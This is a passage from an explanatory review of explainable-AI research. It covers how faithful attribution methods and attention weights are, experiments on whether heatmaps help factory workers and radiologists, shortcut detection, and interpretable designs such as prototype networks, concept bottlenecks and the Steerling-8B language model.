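A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent credit checks. The applicant would do better to reduce her use of credit, which the notice would leave out. If the lender's record of her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in another. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which measure to use. The law requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't define them for factors that work together. This rules out some measures but leaves more than one possible, and a bank that relies on Shapley values still has to justify dividing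 joint effects the way they do.

### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. In a study cited by Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Such a low figure matters to anyone who has to act on one explanation, but it doesn't show that any method is wrong, since the methods measure different things. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, as the identical scores for the lender's AND and OR functions showed.

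Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the baseline, the altered inputs and the other choices behind an attribution. Readers can then at least tell whether two methods produced different results for the same question or were used to address different questions.

### Is attention an explanation?

Language researchers had a similar argument about attention in 2019. A network with attention takes a weighted average of its internal representations of the positions in a text, with weights that add up to 1. Many papers had presented these weights as a heatmap of the words responsible for the output.

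Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a network's output, using networks that read a text in both directions before applying attention. In one film review, most of the attention weight fell on "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. When they moved the weight to "was" and kept everything else fixed, the probability stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of 0.006.

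They found similar results across many texts, both when they shuffled the weights and when they used an adversarial search to find weights as different as possible from the originals. The weights also agreed only weakly with gradients, with average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because the representation at "waste" in the more complex networks already contains information about the words around it, so its weight isn't the weight of that word alone.

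One exception was when a network had identified diabetes from a patient's notes. A few words gave strong evidence, and moving the attention changed the output. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that their alternative weights might be other plausible explanations of the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights offer an explanation, not the only one, so finding a second doesn't make the first false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A typical review in one dataset has 179 words, and the network's output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of 179 weights lead to the same output.

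Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate an original network's outputs while using different attention. They succeeded, but the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested it could. They also set all the attention weights equal and found that accuracy hardly fell on two news datasets, so attention could explain little about the networks' decisions there.

In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those from the adversarial network. The original weights had captured which words were useful for the task. As with ROAR, this is evidence about the words and the labels, and only indirect evidence about how the original network reached its output.

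The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and accepted that their own adversarial networks should worry anyone looking for the one true explanation. Jain and Wallace's experiments are strong evidence against a heatmap if it is supposed to show that the output depended on attention to "waste" and that nothing else would have produced it. They are much weaker evidence if the heatmap only has to show one set of weights that the network used and that was enough to produce the output.

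DeYoung and colleagues later found that attention weights often matched the words people chose better than gradients or LIME did, but scored worst of the three on comprehensiveness on every dataset. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that, for long enough inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights can produce the same output, and tries to restore a single answer.

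Suppose three words have the values 1, −1 and 0. Attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an average of 0.97, and so do weights of 0.975, 0.005 and 0.02. Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that can't affect the result, which leaves the same adjusted weights in both cases, about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. The method gives a unique answer, but a weight of −0.15 is hard to read as a share of attention. Naim and Asher also offer a proof that adjusted weights are never negative, which this example contradicts.

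Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers would always be able to refute explanation methods with counterexamples, as they had been doing, because any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. They proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, so that a method that fails in general could still be useful where it works.

### Behaviour and process

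Even a perfect score on these tests would not show how the network computed its output. All eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues examine use only the network's outputs for the original and altered inputs. The two ways of computing the lender's OR function always give the same outputs, so any explanation would get the same infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for both. These scores therefore can't show that the explanation describes the steps the network used. ROAR can't show this either, because it trains new networks that may work differently from the original.

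Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on an assumption that would close this gap, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The paper does not endorse this assumption, and the two versions of OR show that it is false.

Testing a claim about how a network made a decision requires changing something inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model, comparing each feature's SHAP score with the effect of changing that feature directly. The sizes of the scores and effects had a correlation between 0.26 and 0.28, but their directions were not significantly correlated. The scores therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of whether strengthening one would push the output up or down.

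## Do people make better decisions with these explanations?

People make slightly better decisions, on average, when an AI system's output comes with an explanation, but most of the benefit comes from the output itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people sorted cases into categories, with each answer either right or wrong. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

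People who saw a model's output with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help, and 0.09 higher than people who saw only the output. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 70 per cent of people who had no help, but about 54 per cent of people who saw only the output.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups. Adding an explanation had an effect of 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation, though it averaged 0.11 for attributions and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations.

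Short experiments may underestimate what people could do with practice. A meta-analysis of 74 studies of people working with AI found that, on average, a person and an AI system together do no better than whichever of them is better alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same studies and argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. A doctor who uses the same tool for years might learn when to trust its heatmaps, which a half-hour experiment can't show.

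### Factory workers and radiologists

Some experiments find much larger gains. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two such experiments with professionals. Each randomly assigned people to see an AI system's score for an image, either alone or with a heatmap.

In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards passed. It was 88.6 per cent with the score alone and 96.3 per cent with the heatmap. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct scores, overruled more of the wrong ones (96.9 per cent, against 86.4 per cent) and took no longer.

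In the second study, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. Radiologists with and without heatmaps caught the same share of lesions, 90.4 per cent, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. Radiologists correctly called about 77 per cent of those clear with heatmaps, compared with about 68 per cent without.

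The heatmaps did not help the radiologists catch the AI system's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without, though they followed more of its correct ones (82.1 per cent compared with 72.4 per cent). Senoner and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this experiment and the one with factory workers that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions. Hatherley and colleagues quote that conclusion in defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine, but it holds only for the factory workers.

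The system's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only 5 of the 50 X-rays, so there is little evidence on overruling. Because the system was usually right, agreeing with it more often was a good policy. The extra agreement added about four correct answers per radiologist and lost about a third of one. The same change in behaviour would have helped less with a less accurate system.

The larger gain, in the factory, is also weak evidence about attributions, because the heatmaps there were anomaly maps, which highlight where a board seems to differ from a faultless one. A worker could compare the highlighted spot with a reference picture and see that a component was missing. The map was useful because it pointed to the defect, whether or not it reflected how the system had computed its score.

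Studies with weaker designs can report impressive results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists read 912 images about 25 per cent faster with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and that their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent. But they always read the scans without heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same scans again. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one can affect their results in the next.

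### Over-reliance and empty explanations

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The radiologists' results fit this pattern, but results from other experiments are mixed on whether explanations increase over-reliance. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to automated systems and sometimes increased it. They also cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some cases.

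A systematically biased model is a harder test, because its mistakes follow a pattern that an explanation might be expected to reveal. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included such models in a randomised study of clinicians. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report that the explanations did not offset the harm from the biased models. Senoner and colleagues put the study's gain from explanations at 1.5 percentage points, and suggest that biased explanations may have made the clinicians trust the AI less.

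People may also trust an explanation that contains no information. Hatherley and colleagues report that Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations, which give no insight into a recommendation, and found that people said they trusted the system about as much with these as with real ones. This finding is about stated trust, which can differ from how often people follow a system's advice.

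In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten customer reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. Each review had five highlighted words. In half the reviews, these were the words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other half they were random words from outside the top five. Rahimi and Jain asked participants whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification.

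Participants accepted an average of 4.02 of the five real explanations, but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some highlighted words invent a connection between them. Participants accepted the real explanations more often, so they weren't agreeing with everything. But they were asked whether the words fitted the label, which tests plausibility, and a random word can fit a label well even if the model ignored it.

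### The horse and the tag

Heatmaps have had some of their clearest successes with models that rely on something irrelevant to the task. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of image classifier that uses Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses accurately.

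The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps for both classifiers. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in this widely used collection of 9,963 images had such a tag, but the tags had gone unnoticed.

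Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's output but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the heatmap to decide what to test, and the edits showed that the older classifier depended on the tag.

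The deep network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps, and then confirmed it by changing the padding. Even experts looking for shortcuts could miss a visible one if it didn't look suspicious.

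Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether other people would notice such faults. They trained some networks to rely on a shortcut, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the model might rely on a shortcut and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

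| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much a class depends on a concept the analyst chose in advance, such as stripes, so they work only if someone already suspects the right concept. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad's maps gave the faulty model a 3, while those with no explanation gave it a 4. The lower rating suggests some doubt, but not enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

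These results seem to conflict with the snow experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME's explanations made students much less likely to trust a bad classifier. But the snow was in the photographs the students examined, and it is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps directly and found that attribution methods could highlight a visible tag or stripe if the image contained one. On images without the shortcut, the maps gave little sign of a problem, and no method reliably revealed a blurred background.

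All four attribution methods also raised false alarms, tending to highlight a tag in an image even when the network did not rely on it. Someone who trusted the heatmap alone might therefore reject a sound model, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues' editing mattered. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a way to measure this for any type of explanation, but the necessary information doesn't help users who overlook it.

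### The right place and the wrong answer

In medical imaging, researchers often compare heatmaps with the areas that radiologists mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this for seven saliency methods and ten conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and a separate group marked the same images as a human benchmark. A method scored a hit if the brightest point on its map fell inside the outline.

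Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent. The maps were worst for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, perhaps because Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers an image usually about 2,000 pixels across. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists for two of the ten conditions when the measure was instead the overlap between the marked areas.

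An earlier study found that a single fixed map could do as well as most saliency methods. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) averaged the outlines of collapsed lungs in its training and validation images and used that average as the map for every patient. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did not do significantly better. A heatmap can therefore look reasonable because it covers the area where a disease usually appears, even if it contains little information about the patient.

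Saporta and colleagues explain that when a heatmap matches the radiologists' outlines poorly, the map may have correctly shown that the network relied on the wrong area, or the network may have used the right area and the map may have been wrong. The benchmark can't separate these cases, so a poor match doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful. But the benchmark does show that a doctor shouldn't use the map to find the edges of a lesion.

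The gap in this benchmark was largest for lung lesions, yet heatmaps helped Senoner and colleagues' radiologists assess X-rays for them. The two findings are compatible because the radiologists' gain came from X-rays that had no lesion to locate.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap can indicate that a particular output is wrong, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

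Each possible warning sign received a score on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the training hospital, the concentration of the Grad-CAM heatmap scored 0.484 for one of the networks, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. Adding the heatmap measure to a warning system based on confidence improved the score by no more than 0.011 at any site.

For that network, the heatmap measure made the warning system worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, reports with more concentrated heatmaps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so a rule fitted at the training hospital wrongly treated concentrated heatmaps as a sign of error. Keeping only the more confident half of the network's reports in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 57 to 42 per cent, while keeping the half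 with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50 per cent.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm is based on strong evidence for the disease, located in the chest just as it is when the network is right. For example, a heatmap may show a bright spot on the lung both when the network classifies a harmless shadow as a tumour and when it correctly identifies a real one. In the first case, the heatmap shows that the shadow affected the result, but not that the classification was wrong.

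The type of error and the user's ability to recognise it explain much of the disagreement between the studies. A heatmap helps people catch a fault when the network relies on the wrong part of the image, such as snow or a source tag, and the user can recognise that it is wrong. It helps much less when the network relies on the right part but misclassifies it. The factory workers could judge a highlighted component for themselves, but a highlighted shadow may be as hard for a radiologist to classify as it was for the network.

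Chapagai and colleagues didn't test any doctors, and their measure was coarse. A radiologist might notice that a bright spot lies on a rib, but the measure would count that spot as correctly placed. Their results show that this kind of automatic check adds almost no information beyond the network's own confidence, but they don't rule out that radiologists could learn something from the maps.

### Better decisions and better understanding

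People can make better decisions without learning more about how the network reached its score. The factory workers may have used the heatmap only to decide where to look. Radiologists who had been too ready to see lesions may have become more accurate just by agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

Experiments on understanding use a different task, such as predicting what a model will do. Haag left these out to keep the results comparable, so the pooled effect of 0.09 does not measure whether explanations help people understand a model. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. This supports their claim that explanations can give functional understanding, but it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its internal steps.

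Understanding a model better may also help more in deciding whether to use it than in deciding whether to trust a particular output. If a classifier relies on a tag to identify horses, that is a good reason not to use it, even if it labels most horses correctly. A hospital deciding whether to buy a classifier can group hundreds of heatmaps, look for odd patterns and test them by editing images. A radiologist deciding whether the output for one patient is right has only one heatmap, and so far the network's confidence is a better guide.

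## Do networks built to be interpretable escape the criticism?

Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with models whose own computation is the explanation, such as her three rules for predicting arrests. No one has found such a short set of rules that classifies photographs well, so researchers have redesigned deep networks to let people read the last steps of the computation or see how its parts add up. These designs answer some of the criticism of post-hoc explanations, but much of each network is still as hard to follow as before.

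### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data whose features already mean something, such as age or income. On the Broward County records, her rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one she helped build won a prize.

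She also offers a reason why such models should exist. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy comes close to the best available. Caraker and colleagues found that this variety makes rankings of features unstable, but Rudin sees an advantage in it. If many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to follow. She presents this as a theory to test, and finding the simple model can be hard. The program behind her rule list looks for the list that minimises

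error rate + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute, but problems of this kind quickly become much harder as the data grow.

This evidence applies to courts and lenders, whose data come as tables of meaningful features. Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions the law could forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The evidence applies less to photographs. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images, and that a short rule about a few pixels would make no sense.

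### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin's main example is a network she helped to develop, which later papers call ProtoPNet. It classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, z, that describes one part of the picture.
2. The network compares every cell with a set of stored prototypes. Each prototype, p, is the list of numbers for a patch of one training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
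3. For each prototype, the network keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

*Beyond L₂* (2026) gives the formula for similarity, where d is the distance between z and p:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 0.5 scores 1.6 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7, so close matches score far higher than loose ones.

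Training repeats three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes so that patches lie close to the prototypes of their own class and far from those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so the user has a real picture to look at. The third adjusts the final weights.

A person can follow every step of the network's computation from the similarities onwards. If the head match adds 4.0 to a sparrow's score and the throat match adds 2.5, those two matches are why the score is 6.5. Rudin is right to call them "the actual computations of the model", which no surrogate or saliency map can provide.

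However, the first step is still an ordinary deep network, and it determines which patches count as similar. If a prototype network labels the husky by matching its eye to an eye in a training photograph, the explanation doesn't show which features of the eye made the two match. Rudin herself makes the same complaint about saliency maps. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, lists the problem among the main ones still unsolved.

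### Similar to the network, different to people

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the things the network scores as similar also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this with ProtoPNets trained on photographs of 200 bird species. In one experiment, they took a photograph in which the network had matched a head prototype to the bird's head, then searched for pixel changes, too small for a person to see, that would move the match. After the changes, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity score, and the network still labelled the bird correctly.

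Changes like these don't occur by accident, so the experiment shows what can go wrong rather than what usually does. In their other experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Uneven compression like this could easily happen when a hospital collects images from several sources. A compressed test photograph of one of these species matched its prototypes strongly. The uncompressed original looked almost the same to a person but matched much less well, and the network was less accurate on uncompressed photographs of these species. The network had learned to rely partly on the compression, but its explanation showed only one bird's head beside another.

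Hoffmann and colleagues, who don't reject prototype networks, found that training them on altered images makes their matches more robust but the networks somewhat less accurate. Later designs haven't solved the problem. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports a study in which people compared 1,156 pairs of a prototype and the region it had matched. All but one of the other prototype methods produced less convincing matches than ProtoPNet.

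The user also needs to see where a prototype matched, so these networks still use a heatmap. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes how ProtoPNet enlarges a small grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around roughly the top tenth of the values. But a cell late in a convolutional network can draw on a much larger area than the box, so the match may depend on pixels outside it. The benchmark tests for this by changing the background and checking whether the similarity changes.

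Elhadri and colleagues list many repairs that designers have proposed. One network shows several example patches for each prototype, so the user can guess what the patches have in common. Another scores colour separately from shape and texture. A third replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values for the pixels, so it relies on a post-hoc method even though it was meant to make such methods unnecessary. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) likewise uses a separate method after training to explain the prototypes.

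Prototypes make some faults easier to find and repair. A network for classifying skin lesions learned a prototype of the coloured patches that appeared only beside benign lesions in its training data. A doctor who looks through the prototypes can see this shortcut before using the network on any patient. With an ordinary network, an engineer would have to notice it in the heatmaps of individual photographs. In another design, users mark such prototypes as misleading, and further training stops the network from relearning them.

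### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype has no name, so the user has to work out what it stands for. Concept bottlenecks avoid this by making the network predict named concepts first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design as two functions. The first turns an input x into a list of concept scores c, such as "red wing: 0.9" and "hooked beak: 0.1". The second predicts the label y from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. Each training example needs the correct concepts as well as the correct label.

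The second function is as readable as a short scoring sheet. A user who thinks a concept score is wrong can also correct it by hand and see how the label changes, which directly tests the network's real computation. The first function, however, is an ordinary deep network. An explanation such as "red wing: 0.9" doesn't show how the network computed 0.9, or whether the score depended on the wing at all.

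The score may also contain more than its name suggests, a fault called leakage. Suppose a network has to tell three birds apart using only the concept "red wing". Species A and B have red wings and C doesn't, so an honest yes or no could never separate A from B. But the first function might learn to give A 0.95, B 0.85 and C 0.1. With c as the concept score, the second function could then use these class scores:

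- A: 10 · (c − 0.9)
- B: 0
- C: 10 · (0.5 − c)

Species A scores highest when the red-wing concept has a value of 0.95, B when it is 0.85, and C when it is 0.1. The network labels all three correctly, and every step after the concept is a simple sum. A user would read both 0.95 and 0.85 as high confidence that the wing is red, although the difference between them determines whether the network chooses A or B.

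Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing its score has exactly the effect that the weights predict, but its name would mislead an auditor checking for discrimination.

The usual remedy is to train the two functions separately. The second function learns from the correct concept labels, so errors in the final label can't cause the first to encode extra information in its scores. In the bird example, however, the network then couldn't distinguish A from B. To recover the lost accuracy, designers must add more concepts or pass other information to the second function. Some later versions pass it through unlabelled concepts alongside the named ones, which restores accuracy but makes part of the explanation unreadable.

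### Contributions that add up

A third approach keeps the heatmap but makes it part of the computation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) starts from an ordinary vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and represents each by a list of numbers. An extra list, the class token, gathers information for the final decision. In every layer, attention mixes information among all the lists, and a small network then transforms each one. After a few layers, every patch's list contains information from the whole photograph, so nobody can say what one patch contributed.

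Their network, HiT, removes most of this mixing. The patches don't attend to each other, and the class token only adds up what it takes from them, without passing through the small network. The last layer is linear, so the score of a class is exactly

score = Σ over layers Σ over patches (contribution of that patch in that layer)

HiT divides any constants equally among the patches. Adding up each patch's contributions over the layers gives a heatmap without requiring a gradient or baseline. The heatmap changed substantially when Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

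Even when the patches' contributions add up exactly to the score, they don't always show what would happen without a patch, because attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose two patches each get a weight of ½ and have values of 4 and 2. They contribute 2 and 1, so the score is 3. If we leave out the second patch, the first gets a weight of 1 and the score rises to 4, even though the second had contributed +1. If we instead set the second patch's value to 0 and keep its weight, the score falls to 2, as its contribution suggests. Here too, the result depends on how we remove the patch.

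B-cos networks, which Jeanneret and colleagues use for comparison, reduce the whole computation for one input to a weighted sum of its features:

f(x) = w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ

These networks are designed to push their weights to line up with patterns in the input, so a person can recognise what a map of the weights shows. But the weights are different for every input, and the formula doesn't show how the network arrived at them.

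In both designs, the heatmap accurately shows how the score divides up, which Grad-CAM can't guarantee. But neither design answers Rudin's objection to heatmaps. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that HiT "shows where the decision was made, but not which features were used".

The cost in accuracy is clear from their results, which give the percentage of test photographs that each network labelled correctly:

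| Network | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer (DeiT3), larger | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| HiT, larger | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| B-cos, larger | 74.4 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary transformer (DeiT3), smaller | 81.4 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| HiT, smaller | 71.4 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 85.2 |
| B-cos, smaller | 69.2 | – | – | – |
| ProtoPFormer, smaller | – | 84.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

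Jeanneret and colleagues call HiT's loss of accuracy reasonable, but on ImageNet the larger version makes about 50 per cent more mistakes than the ordinary transformer (error rates of 25.0 and 16.4 per cent).

ProtoPFormer, a prototype network built on a transformer, loses much less accuracy and even gains a little on birds. This fits Rudin's statement that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they come from. But Elhadri and colleagues list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people rarely use prototype networks, so results on a few collections of birds, dogs and cars may overstate their accuracy.

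The difference is probably because ProtoPFormer lets information mix freely in the layers before the prototypes, while HiT restricts this mixing. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Jeanneret and colleagues let neighbouring patches mix through small convolutions. The accuracy of a small HiT rose from 65.6 to 75.9 per cent, but the contributions of individual patches were no longer separate. In these examples, only the networks whose early layers stayed opaque kept their accuracy.

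### An interpretable language model

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, have taken the concept bottleneck much further with a language model called Steerling-8B. It has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They think post-hoc methods fail for a common reason. Ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so nothing makes its internal values correspond to meaningful units or gives it a sensible response to a missing word. A post-hoc method assumes that such structure exists and tries to recover it afterwards. Madsen and colleagues propose building the structure in, and they call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

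- Agreement: the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal value. If Δ is the actual change in the output and Δ̂ is the change the scores predict, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are of a kind the model met during training.

Agreement is close to what Yeh and colleagues' infidelity metric measures, and gradients can fail this condition. Deleting words can fail the validity condition, which addresses the out-of-distribution problem.

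Steerling-8B meets the second condition for missing words because it was trained to fill in words hidden behind a special mask. The mask came to mean "no information here", so analysts can use it as a baseline that the model can already handle.

For concepts, the model has an extra module just before its output. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used a program to label the training text with them. The module splits the model's internal state at each position into three parts, and the score of each possible next word is their exact sum:

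score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If the concept "publishing" adds 1.2 to the score of the word "journal", switching it off in the module lowers that score by exactly 1.2, so the explanation matches the model's behavior perfectly for this kind of change. Extra terms in the training objective reward the model for detecting the right concepts, keeping the named and unnamed parts distinct, and making the remainder small.

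Changes elsewhere in the model show why validity matters. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's pattern to earlier layers, roughly a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly they added the pattern. The model had not been trained on such changes. In a controlled comparison, some training on them raised a combined score for fluency and expression of the concept from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2.

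### What the language model costs, and what it still hides

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the module shifted the curve of performance against computing power slightly for the worse, and that the shift stayed the same size as computing power increased. The module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B.

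On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the scores don't show how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. The comparison also covers only models from 2023 to early 2025. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against 55.4 for the best of five other models. The results show that a usable interpretable language model is possible, but not yet that one can match the best models of its size.

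By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concept module accounted for 89 per cent of the scores after the final training, and the remainder for 11 per cent. But the 89 per cent includes the unnamed concepts, of which there are three times as many as named ones, so a user can see that most of a score came from the module and still have no names for much of it. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because removing it altogether reduced the model's abilities too much.

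Leakage is also still possible. Early in training, the module often received the correct concept labels instead of the model's own predictions, which made it harder for the model to hide extra information in those predictions. Madsen and colleagues phased this out as training went on, because a model in use has no correct labels. Training then encourages leakage again, although the reward for detecting the right concepts still discourages it. To check the concept names, they had another language model rate how well the words each concept favoured matched its description, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

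For input words, Steerling-8B still uses integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The mask is better than an arbitrary baseline, but the method runs the model on blends of mask and word, which never appeared in training. The scores also needn't satisfy agreement, because when either of two words is enough to produce the output, both can get credit even though hiding just one changes nothing. Since the model was trained with masks, an analyst would learn more by hiding the words directly.

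Prototype networks can learn different prototypes each time they are trained, which makes their explanations hard to compare. Fixing the list of named concepts in advance helps with this problem. Explanations from two versions of Steerling would use the same named concepts, though the versions could still rely on different ones.

### The computation before the concepts

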